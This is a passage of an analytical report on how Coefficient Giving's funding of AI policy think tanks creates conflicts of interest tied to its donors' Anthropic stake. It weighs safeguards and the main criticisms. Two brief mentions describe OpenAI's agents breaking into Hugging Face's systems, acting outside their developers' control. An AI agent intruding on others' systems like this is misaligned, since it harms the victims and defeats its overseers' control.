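The wider AI safety field has remained willing to criticise Anthropic. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters to demand a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". These critics are not necessarily Coefficient Giving's grantees, so their criticism is weak evidence about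 the independence of think tanks that rely on its funding.

On this evidence, the charge that the funding exists to serve Anthropic is weak. Open Philanthropy chose AI as a cause six years before the company existed, and several proposals its grantees have developed would cost Anthropic money. It is more plausible that friendship, marriage and a valuable shareholding may make people at the funder more likely to accept arguments that suit Anthropic when they are unsure about a policy. Nobody has tested this, and doing so would be hard.

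A conflict of interest can do damage even if nobody acts on it. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate. One was Redwood Research, which had received $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Coefficient Giving has since recommended more than $70 million over two years to expand Redwood's work. If OpenAI disliked the findings, it could point out that Redwood's main donors had invested in its closest rival, even if the findings were correct.

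Alexander Berger has tried to dispel this suspicion. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he told Smith, adding that he didn't think Coefficient Giving had the same personal stake as others in the rivalry between the two companies. Smith called Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expected it to be one of the main channels for their donations.

### What pledged shares leave in place

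By moving their shares to a nonprofit, Moskovitz and Tuna gave up any profit they could have spent on themselves, but they still want more money to give away. They had already intended to give away the vast majority of their wealth, so before the transfer, an extra $1 billion in the stake's value would have meant nearly $1 billion more for causes they care about, and it probably still would. They also keep whatever influence comes from giving the money away.

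Their grantees may benefit in the same way. Reid wrote on 30 November 2026 that Coefficient Giving expected considerably more money from Good Ventures in the coming years. Anthropic's listing 11 days earlier is likely part of the reason, though he did not mention the company. If so, the budget of a think tank that has had no contact with Anthropic could still depend partly on the company's share price.

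The next group of donors will be even more financially exposed to AI. Anthropic's seven founders have made non-binding pledges to give 80% of their shares to charity. Quiroz-Gutierrez put their combined holdings at roughly $142 billion, so the pledges come to about $114 billion. The company has promised another 5% of its shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

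If a new liability law reduced Anthropic's value by 10%, the founders' pledged shares would lose about $11 billion, roughly 80 times what Coefficient Giving's governance team directed in 2025. A think tank funded by the founders could still recommend the law, but its donors would have less to give if the law passed. One commenter quoted by Transformer predicted that donors from the AI industry would hesitate "to bite the hand that feeds them". The commenter also warned that groups taking such money could look like a lobbying arm for Anthropic's shareholders.

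A crash in AI shares would threaten every grantee at once, including those that had always criticised the companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Moskovitz, like other funders of AI safety, has a lot of his wealth tied to AI. TNW argues that a crash would shrink budgets for checking AI just as the case for checking it grew stronger. Chen asked advisers how likely the leading AI companies were to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One adviser passed on an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher.

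Another adviser thought a crash might not matter so much, because safety funding would be less useful if AI had stalled. That is partly right, since fewer new dangers would appear. But companies and governments would still be using existing models, and a company short of money might cut its safety staff first. Two- and three-year grants give think tanks some time to adjust if the donors have already set the money aside.

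### Safeguards

The most common safeguard is a published list of donors, which lets readers judge a report with its funding in mind, but many institutes don't publish such a list. *Big Ideas and Big Money* (2025), by Ben Freeman and Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, reported that more than a third of the 50 leading American think tanks it examined disclosed nothing about their donors.

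Even an honest donor list can mislead if it gives only names, because a reader who sees Good Ventures among 20 donors can't tell whether it supplied 5% of the budget or 90%. Transformer does better by naming its main funder in the articles where the connection matters. A think tank could do the same in a report on liability for AI companies, and add that the funder's donors had put a large Anthropic stake in a nonprofit.

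Editorial control protects think tanks from direct orders by donors. Under a typical agreement, the donor may suggest a subject but can't approve the conclusions or stop publication. Such agreements, like the Horizon Institute's rules on donors, don't affect which researchers get funded or what a nervous director decides not to publish.

A cap on any one donor's share of a think tank's income directly addresses the fear of losing that donor. An institute can usually survive losing 20% of its income by cutting costs, but losing 80% may force it to close. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures have limited their support for GiveWell's operations to 20% of its operating expenses, so they already accept such a cap in at least one case.

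Few AI policy groups could meet that limit today. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy received about $5.8 million a year from its 2025 grant. To keep the grant and stay under 20%, it would need a budget of about $29 million a year, with $23 million from other donors. Otherwise, it would have to shrink drastically. A cap that started high and fell over five or six years would be more realistic, and would give the funder a reason to help its grantees find other donors. The public support test in tax law could not replace such a cap because it is too easy to get around.

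Recusal means that a person with a conflict takes no part in a decision. It works best when only one person has the conflict, as with Matheny. He gave up his post at Anthropic's trust instead, which was probably simpler than withdrawing from part of RAND's work. Coefficient Giving could also use recusal for investigators who disclose a close relationship with a grantee. Recusal is much less useful when the main donors have the conflict, because the remaining staff still work for an organisation that Tuna chairs.

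METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It said it was usually stricter in practice and had turned down donations to protect its impartiality. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, accepts no money from frontier AI developers or their employees. Epoch AI does accept money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety and two technical research groups had no published policy on donations from frontier developers' employees when Transformer wrote about them in March 2026.

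METR's rule makes most sense for organisations that judge particular companies. A think tank that writes about export controls has less reason to refuse a junior engineer's donation, but still has a strong reason to refuse a founder's. The rule also doesn't cover money that comes through an intermediary. If an Anthropic founder gives to a fund at Coefficient Giving, which then supports a think tank, the think tank has taken nothing directly from an executive. To close this gap, a think tank would have to ask Coefficient Giving who supplied the money for each grant, and publish the answer.

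Shareholders and employees of AI companies may soon be the largest new source of money for AI policy work. A think tank that refuses all of their money may become more dependent on Coefficient Giving, because it may have no other funder to ask. Most think tanks would probably do better to accept modest gifts from many employees, refuse money from executives and the companies themselves, and publish each large donor's share of the budget.

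## Arguments for and against funders steering policy

One objection is that it is undemocratic for one couple, Moskovitz and Tuna, to decide through their funding which think tanks have the staff to write at all. This objection would still apply if every funded think tank wrote exactly what it believed and the couple had never owned shares in an AI company.

### What voters and markets leave out

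Cari Tuna and Alexander Berger both defend this funding as a way to pay for public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped to pay. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Protection from an AI catastrophe would benefit everyone, including people who paid nothing for it.
2. Companies answer to shareholders and earn far more from making a model more capable than from making it safer.
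3. Governments answer to voters, who rarely demand action on an unfamiliar danger.
4. A foundation answers to neither, so it can pay for what both neglect.
5. Foundations should therefore pay for work on AI risk, including policy work.

Tuna told Stanford PACS that this freedom to take risks is one of philanthropy's most underused advantages. Berger told Smith he thinks philanthropy is the right source of money for "non-majoritarian" causes, which have a strong ethical case but might never win a majority of votes or find paying customers.

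The third step was more convincing in 2015 than it is now. In a Politico poll that Forlini cites, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. If most voters are worried, AI safety is no longer obviously a cause that lacks majority support, and the argument depends more on Berger's other point, that government moves too slowly.

The argument's steps also support only part of its conclusion. Research on how to test a model burdens nobody, and if it fails, the donor has lost some money. But a licensing law binds people who never agreed to it, and some of them would be worse off. Tuna said that funders with this much freedom are "constantly making decisions you can't fully defend yet", an attitude that is sensible toward a vaccine experiment but worrying toward a law.

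Defenders can reply that legislators, not think tanks, pass laws and have to face voters afterwards. That is a good reply but an incomplete one, because legislators choose among the proposals in front of them. The public goods argument is therefore strongest for research and training, and weaker for a campaign for one rule.

### Lending expertise to government

Officials without their own AI experts will rely on outside ones, and AI companies have many to offer. Philanthropy can supply experts who have no product to sell, which should lead to better decisions. Berger told Smith that the United States, Britain and other countries have set up government AI safety institutes but struggled to retain staff.

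The best reply is that free fellows let government put off paying for its own specialists. A Horizon fellow costs up to $153,000 in the first year, so providing one for each of the 535 members of Congress would cost up to about $82 million, which Congress could easily afford. A member who can get a specialist for free has less reason to ask for that money, although a member who has had a good fellow may become more willing to hire a specialist.

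Experts also bring their own priorities. Someone who has spent five years studying the risk of losing control of AI will read an AI bill differently from someone who has spent five years studying discriminatory lending software. An official who borrows only the first kind of expert will be better informed but will still miss things.

### Does philanthropy offset industry money?

Defenders also argue that without philanthropy, lawmakers would hear mainly from the AI companies they regulate, which spend heavily on influence. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, as saying that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". Whether he is right depends on the kind of spending.

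Companies are far ahead in lobbying. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted $20 million in federal lobbying by 11 technology and AI companies and their trade associations in the first three months of 2026. At that rate they would spend $80 million in a year, though on all issues, not just AI. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million from July to September.

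Firms that specialise in AI spend less, but their spending is growing quickly. POGO found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the same three months, 61% more than a year earlier. The firms have different aims, and Anthropic supports some regulation. It spent $3.53 million in the first half of the year and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report.

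Election money is much more evenly matched. OpenAI's president and some of the company's investors finance Leading the Future, which favours lighter rules. It is a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Its rival, Public First, favours stricter rules. The two biggest AI groups had raised more than $200 million in total, according to a CNBC analysis reposted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026).

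By late June, the stricter side had spent more on elections, according to Transformer figures cited by Fortune (2026), but a single contest distorts both sides' totals. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing one New York candidate, Alex Bores.

Anthropic gave Public First Action, the nonprofit in the Public First network, $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Many people had assumed that the first gift would pay for political advertisements, as Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* explains, but Anthropic (2026) states that the group cannot use either gift to influence elections. The money counts as industry spending on public education and policy in support of more regulation.

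Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by 30 June, before Anthropic's second gift, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). So about $60 million came from donors other than Anthropic. The group doesn't have to name its donors, so outsiders can't tell how much came from the philanthropists who also fund think tanks.

Philanthropists spend far more on policy research than AI companies do. In August 2026, OpenAI announced grants to 14 projects at institutions including the conservative American Enterprise Institute, the Progressive Policy Institute and the Tax Foundation. *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that the projects would share $1 million, or about $71,000 each, plus up to the same amount in credits for using OpenAI's models. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy alone receives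 about $5.8 million a year from its Coefficient Giving grant.

| Type of spending | Companies, or groups favouring lighter rules | Philanthropists, or groups favouring stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| Federal lobbying | $20 million by 11 companies and their trade associations in three months of 2026 | About $4 million in known AI grants from the Action Fund's recent filings, not all of it for lobbying |
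| Political fundraising | $125 million by Leading the Future in 2025 | Over $80 million by Public First Action by June 2026, including $20 million from Anthropic that it can't spend on elections |
| Election spending to late June 2026 | $22 million | Nearly $28 million |
| Policy research and training | $1 million in OpenAI's August 2026 grants, plus credits | $140 million directed by Coefficient Giving's governance team in 2025, which also paid for other work |

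The last row understates what companies spend, because it covers only one round of OpenAI grants and many think tanks don't name their donors. Companies also have advantages besides donations, because they know their own models best, employ policy staff and can warn politicians that investment will go elsewhere. Even so, industry grants would have to be many times larger than the known ones to match Coefficient Giving's.

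The offset argument therefore holds for lobbying but not for research, where Coefficient Giving outspends the companies it is supposed to balance. Steinhauser's claim was also wrong about elections, at least up to June.

Election money has also bought less than its donors hoped. Fortune concluded that AI companies got very little for their spending across 35 elections. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans that AI super PACs backed lost in November. But unlike elections, the computing threshold in a reporting rule gets almost no attention, so a think tank may have more influence over it than a super PAC has over a seat in Congress, at a fraction of the cost.

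### Private wealth and public rules

Even if rich donors on opposing sides balanced each other perfectly, everyone else would still be left out. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) raises this objection to the more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups before the midterms. That sum includes Anthropic's money, so it funded both sides of the argument. The report criticizes corporate spending on elections, which charities may not fund, but its main objection, that large sums drown out ordinary people's views, also applies to policy philanthropy.

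Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, makes the best-known case against foundations in his 2018 book *Just Giving*. In outline:

1. Citizens of a democracy should have a roughly equal say over the rules that bind them.
2. A large foundation gives its donors a much bigger say, and nobody can vote them out or take their business elsewhere.
3. The tax system subsidises that power.
4. Large foundations are therefore hard to justify in a democracy unless they do something valuable that other institutions can't.

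The subsidy is large. Someone who sells $100 million of shares that originally cost almost nothing owes about $24 million in federal tax. Giving the shares to a foundation avoids that tax and usually also brings an income tax deduction. The donor alone decides how the money is used, while the public gives up the tax revenue.

Gyauch-Lewis (2026) makes a harsher version of the argument in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in the left-leaning New Republic, claiming that Silicon Valley's elite embraced effective altruism because it justified the oligarchy they wanted. This claim about motives is hard to test. Reich's argument doesn't depend on it, since donors have the same unelected power whether or not they are sincere.

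The best defence comes from Reich himself, who argues that foundations can run long, risky experiments that politicians avoid because of the next election and companies avoid because of their next financial results. If an experiment works, the public can decide through its government whether to adopt it. Foundations with different priorities can also support a greater variety of causes than a majority would choose.

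Open Philanthropy's AI grants fit the first part of this defence well, since few politicians would have spent public money on AI risk in 2015, but they fit the second part less well. Other scientists can check the result of a vaccine trial, whereas a campaign for a reporting rule produces at best a rule, and little evidence of what the grant contributed. State laws come closer to the kind of experiment Reich has in mind. Other states can, for example, see what Illinois's independent audits find before requiring their own.

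Reich also complains that a foundation can impose a dead donor's wishes for centuries. This complaint applies less to Good Ventures. Tuna told Stanford PACS that she and Moskovitz are approaching a rate of giving that would use up their fortune.

### One worldview in a small field

An official has time for only a few advisers, so if one funder has picked most of the experienced people in a young field, the official may rarely hear other views.

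The evidence for the first half of this argument is good. Campos and Schiff report that by 2023 Open Philanthropy had given $330 million in grants to reduce extreme AI risks. They write that the importance of this money is "difficult to overstate", and that it let the funder express its strategic preferences and ideology through many channels. They also cite critics who call AI safety a "near-monoculture", and trace its habits of thought partly to online communities devoted to rational thinking and to utilitarian philosophy.

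Effective altruists are also an unusual group. A 2024 survey that Forlini quotes found that about 69% were male, 75% were white and 70% leaned left, with an average age of 32. These figures are for the movement as a whole, not Coefficient Giving's grantees, but many people in AI policy entered the field through effective altruism.

The main reply is that the money added voices instead of replacing them. Without Open Philanthropy, the field might have been smaller and no more varied. The groups it funded also disagree about important issues, such as licences and state laws.

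Both sides have a point, because a grant to one think tank doesn't reduce another's budget, but seats at a Senate hearing are limited. If a hearing has four witnesses and three come from groups with the same main funder, only one seat is left for everyone else. Groups that disagree about licences may also share an assumption they rarely debate, such as that transformative AI will arrive soon. An official who hears from both sides of the licensing debate could think the assumption was settled.

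### Whether future risks displace present harms

AI already affects who gets a job interview, a loan or a visit from the police. Critics argue that donors have spent heavily to direct limited public attention towards catastrophes that may never happen, and that people harmed by existing systems get less help as a result. Critics quoted by Politico in 2023 made this complaint about the Horizon fellows.

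Campos and Schiff distinguish AI ethics researchers, who concentrate on bias, transparency and the distribution of power, from the community that Open Philanthropy funds, which concentrates on extreme risks. The two groups share many concerns, such as privacy, manipulation and lost jobs. The ethics community has been unusually successful with governments, whose AI strategies very often discuss ethics at length. That success is hard to reconcile with the claim that talk of catastrophe has pushed ethics off the agenda.

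Experiments support the same conclusion. In a 2025 study in the journal PNAS, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. However, unlike these readers, a congressional committee with time for only one AI bill has to choose which worry to act on.

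Incident-reporting laws can reveal discriminatory systems as well as dangerous ones if lawmakers define "incident" broadly enough. The laws that resemble Luke Muehlhauser's ideas mostly define it narrowly, focusing on catastrophic harm and the largest developers, so they offer little to someone wrongly rejected by a hiring program.

Calling AI's risks "speculative" has become harder to defend. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Berger told Smith that events now match what his colleagues predicted years ago. This one break-in shows that AI systems can act outside their developers' control, but not that they could cause a global disaster.

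The rest of the objection is about money. Coefficient Giving's calls for AI governance proposals require a connection to catastrophic risk, so a group that studies discriminatory lending has to find funding elsewhere. Other foundations therefore have a reason to fund such work. Coefficient Giving is to blame only if its grants draw away people or attention that the work would otherwise have had, and nobody seems to have measured whether they do.

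### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of rich effective altruists had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. As evidence, he cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Fortune reported the claim in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025).

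Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who maps the groups that warn about AI. She had traced more than $1 billion to a few donors, including Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype. She identified Open Philanthropy as by far the largest donor. In a later version of her map, she put the total at $2.9 billion.

Such totals are good evidence that a few donors dominate the field, but they do little to show that the money pays for propaganda. Weiss-Blatt's earlier figure covered money for studying or reducing existential risk, and her map included university laboratories and blogs as well as campaign groups. Much of the money pays for technical research that few voters have heard of, and only part of the governance money goes to persuading the public.

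Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post article on a report by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group. According to the article, a network centred on Coefficient Giving has spent $5.9 billion, of which $611 million, about a tenth, went to candidates, AI safety organisations and groups that hide their donors. The rest probably includes a lot of ordinary charity, such as malaria nets, because Good Ventures has given more than $5 billion to all causes.

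The Post also quoted the director of Build American AI without mentioning that the group belongs to Leading the Future's network. According to a Wired article that Pixel Envy cites, marketing agencies have offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread Build American AI's warnings about China. Any argument that paying to change public opinion discredits a cause therefore applies to Build American AI's cause as well.

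### The government joins in

In mid-September 2026, after several leading figures in AI had called for slower development, the administration took up the attack. Trump told Nvidia's chief executive that the idea of AI taking over the world was "a hoax". The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, called the ideology behind the safety movement "pretty dystopian". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) names Coefficient Giving as an organisation linked to effective altruism. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026), published by Semafor, describes a wider social media campaign.

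The administration mainly argues that safety rules would cause the United States to fall behind China. This is a serious argument against some of the grantees' proposals, such as limits on the growth of capabilities. It applies poorly to others, since several grantees have worked on keeping advanced chips out of China.

Open Philanthropy had already replied to Sacks in 2025, when a spokesperson told Roytburg that technology had "drastically improved human well-being", that AI could do enormous good but also posed unprecedented risks, and that the organisation supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage them. The philosopher Peter Singer, who helped to launch effective altruism, answered the administration in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026). He pointed to GiveWell, which has directed $1.4 billion to charities that it expects to save more than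 340,000 lives. His reply defends the movement's health charities well, but someone can admire those charities and still think that the same donors have too much influence over AI law.

### What the polls say about manufactured fear

Sacks's comparison with China can't show what caused the difference. The two countries also differ in their media, politics and recent economic growth, so donors' spending is only one of many possible explanations. A better test would compare the United States with other rich democracies where these donors spend little.

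Much of the public's hostility to AI is about issues that Coefficient Giving hardly works on. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, mainly for environmental and quality-of-life reasons. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people's worries are cheating, bias and lost jobs, "not the ones the billionaires talk about".

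The finding that 63% see at least a moderate risk to humanity is harder to separate from these donors' influence, because they have paid people to study and publicise that danger. Tuna told Stanford PACS that Coefficient Giving supports journalism to inform the public about AI. The Center for AI Safety, an Open Philanthropy grantee, organised a 2023 statement about extinction that led to worldwide news coverage. This work has probably had some effect on public opinion.

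But the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have given similar warnings, even though they have a strong commercial reason to reassure people. Forlini also reports that opposition to AI seemed to grow after the administration began its campaign against "doomers". Donors have probably made the fear of catastrophe somewhat more common and much better informed, but they can't have created all of the public's distrust. Knowing who funded a warning also doesn't settle whether it is true.

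### Coordination, evaluators and conservative allies

Another attack from the right appeared in the Stanford Review, a student newspaper. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleges that philanthropies, research groups and political committees planned together to win support for a government-imposed slowdown. Coordination is normal in politics, and AI companies do it through trade associations. It becomes objectionable when groups that share a donor and a plan present themselves as unconnected, and disclosure would prevent that.

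Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares AI safety groups to the organisations that fought disinformation on social media, which it accuses of censorship. It objects that the people who define the danger are also proposed as its official evaluators. The comparison is strained, but the objection is sound, because an evaluator such as METR gains work and authority if governments accept its warnings. Regulators could reduce this conflict of interest by publishing the test methods and choosing several evaluators with different funders.

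Funders are also accused of "astroturfing", in which rich interests pose as a popular movement. Some of Trump's allies suspect this of Humans First, a campaign aimed at his supporters. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* describes the part that effective altruists played in the campaign's origins. More than 60 people loyal to Trump, including Steve Bannon, signed a Humans First letter asking him to examine and approve the most powerful AI models before release.

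Now that Good Ventures will consider funding more right-of-centre AI work, it risks being accused of buying conservative allies instead of favouring the left. Conservative groups can best guard against this charge by naming their donors before journalists do and by saying openly when they disagree with those donors.

### Jeff Hauser's challenge

Critics on the left have attacked the AI safety movement for being too cautious. Jeff Hauser heads the Revolving Door Project, which scrutinises the executive branch. In *Taking AI Safety Seriously* (2026), he argues that if AI safety advocates really believe humanity could die out, they should accept policies they would otherwise dislike to deal with that threat, much as a cancer patient accepts the side effects of chemotherapy.

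The argument is somewhat persuasive when applied to Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving funds the Institute for Progress, which wants data centres built faster, and Muehlhauser did not want to slow AI down yet. One might expect someone who feared extinction within a few years to support almost anything that delayed it, including local opposition to data centres.

Muehlhauser's published views suggest the reply that a drastic measure is worth its side effects only if it works, and an early slowdown might not, especially if companies moved their data centres to countries with weaker security. Hauser's argument therefore doesn't prove that Coefficient Giving is insincere, but it does make it reasonable to ask which drastic measures the funder would support, and at what level of risk. Coefficient Giving has not published a clear answer.

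Smith raised a different concern from the left, that Silicon Valley donors neglect American democracy while it may be falling apart. Berger replied that Coefficient Giving spends some money on the United States, but that other causes have far fewer funders. That answer is consistent with Coefficient Giving's own three tests, but it will not satisfy people who think safe AI policy requires a working democracy.

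### Which objections disclosure or new funders could meet

Several of these objections would apply equally to a foundation that funded think tanks to work on schools or taxes. Others depend on Coefficient Giving's dominance of a small field or on its donors' other interests.

| Objection | Applies to | Would more disclosure help? | Would more funders help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unelected donors influence public rules | All policy philanthropy | Partly, since officials could weigh advice with its funding in mind | Little, since the new donors would be unelected too |
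| Taxpayers subsidise donors' choices | All tax-deductible giving | No | No |
| One worldview dominates | Mainly this funder, because of its share of the field | A little | Yes, if new donors choose their own grants and think differently |
| Present harms get less attention | Funders that concentrate on catastrophic risk | A little | Yes, if they pay for work on those harms |
| Donors secretly organise public opinion | Any funder or company that hides its role | Yes | Little |
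| Donors have a stake in Anthropic | This funder, and future donors from Anthropic | Partly | Yes, if their wealth comes from elsewhere |

Coefficient Giving could address the suspicion of secrecy fairly easily by publishing how much of its AI governance money goes to research, training and public persuasion, and which donor paid for each grant. It could also list the political donations of the people who govern it alongside its charitable grants. Critics would then have less excuse for counting grants for malaria nets as spending on propaganda, and better evidence of anything improper they found.

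Variety is harder to achieve, because a funder can't easily choose people who see what it has missed. It could let outsiders with no ties to effective altruism award a small part of the budget. Five percent of what the governance team directed in 2025 would be $7 million a year, at least three times the value of OpenAI's August grants. Some of it would probably go to projects that Coefficient Giving's staff thought mistaken.

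Neither remedy answers Reich's basic objection, which is about who has power rather than how openly or in how many ways they use it. Only public institutions can answer it, by hiring enough of their own experts to judge the advice that donors and companies pay for.
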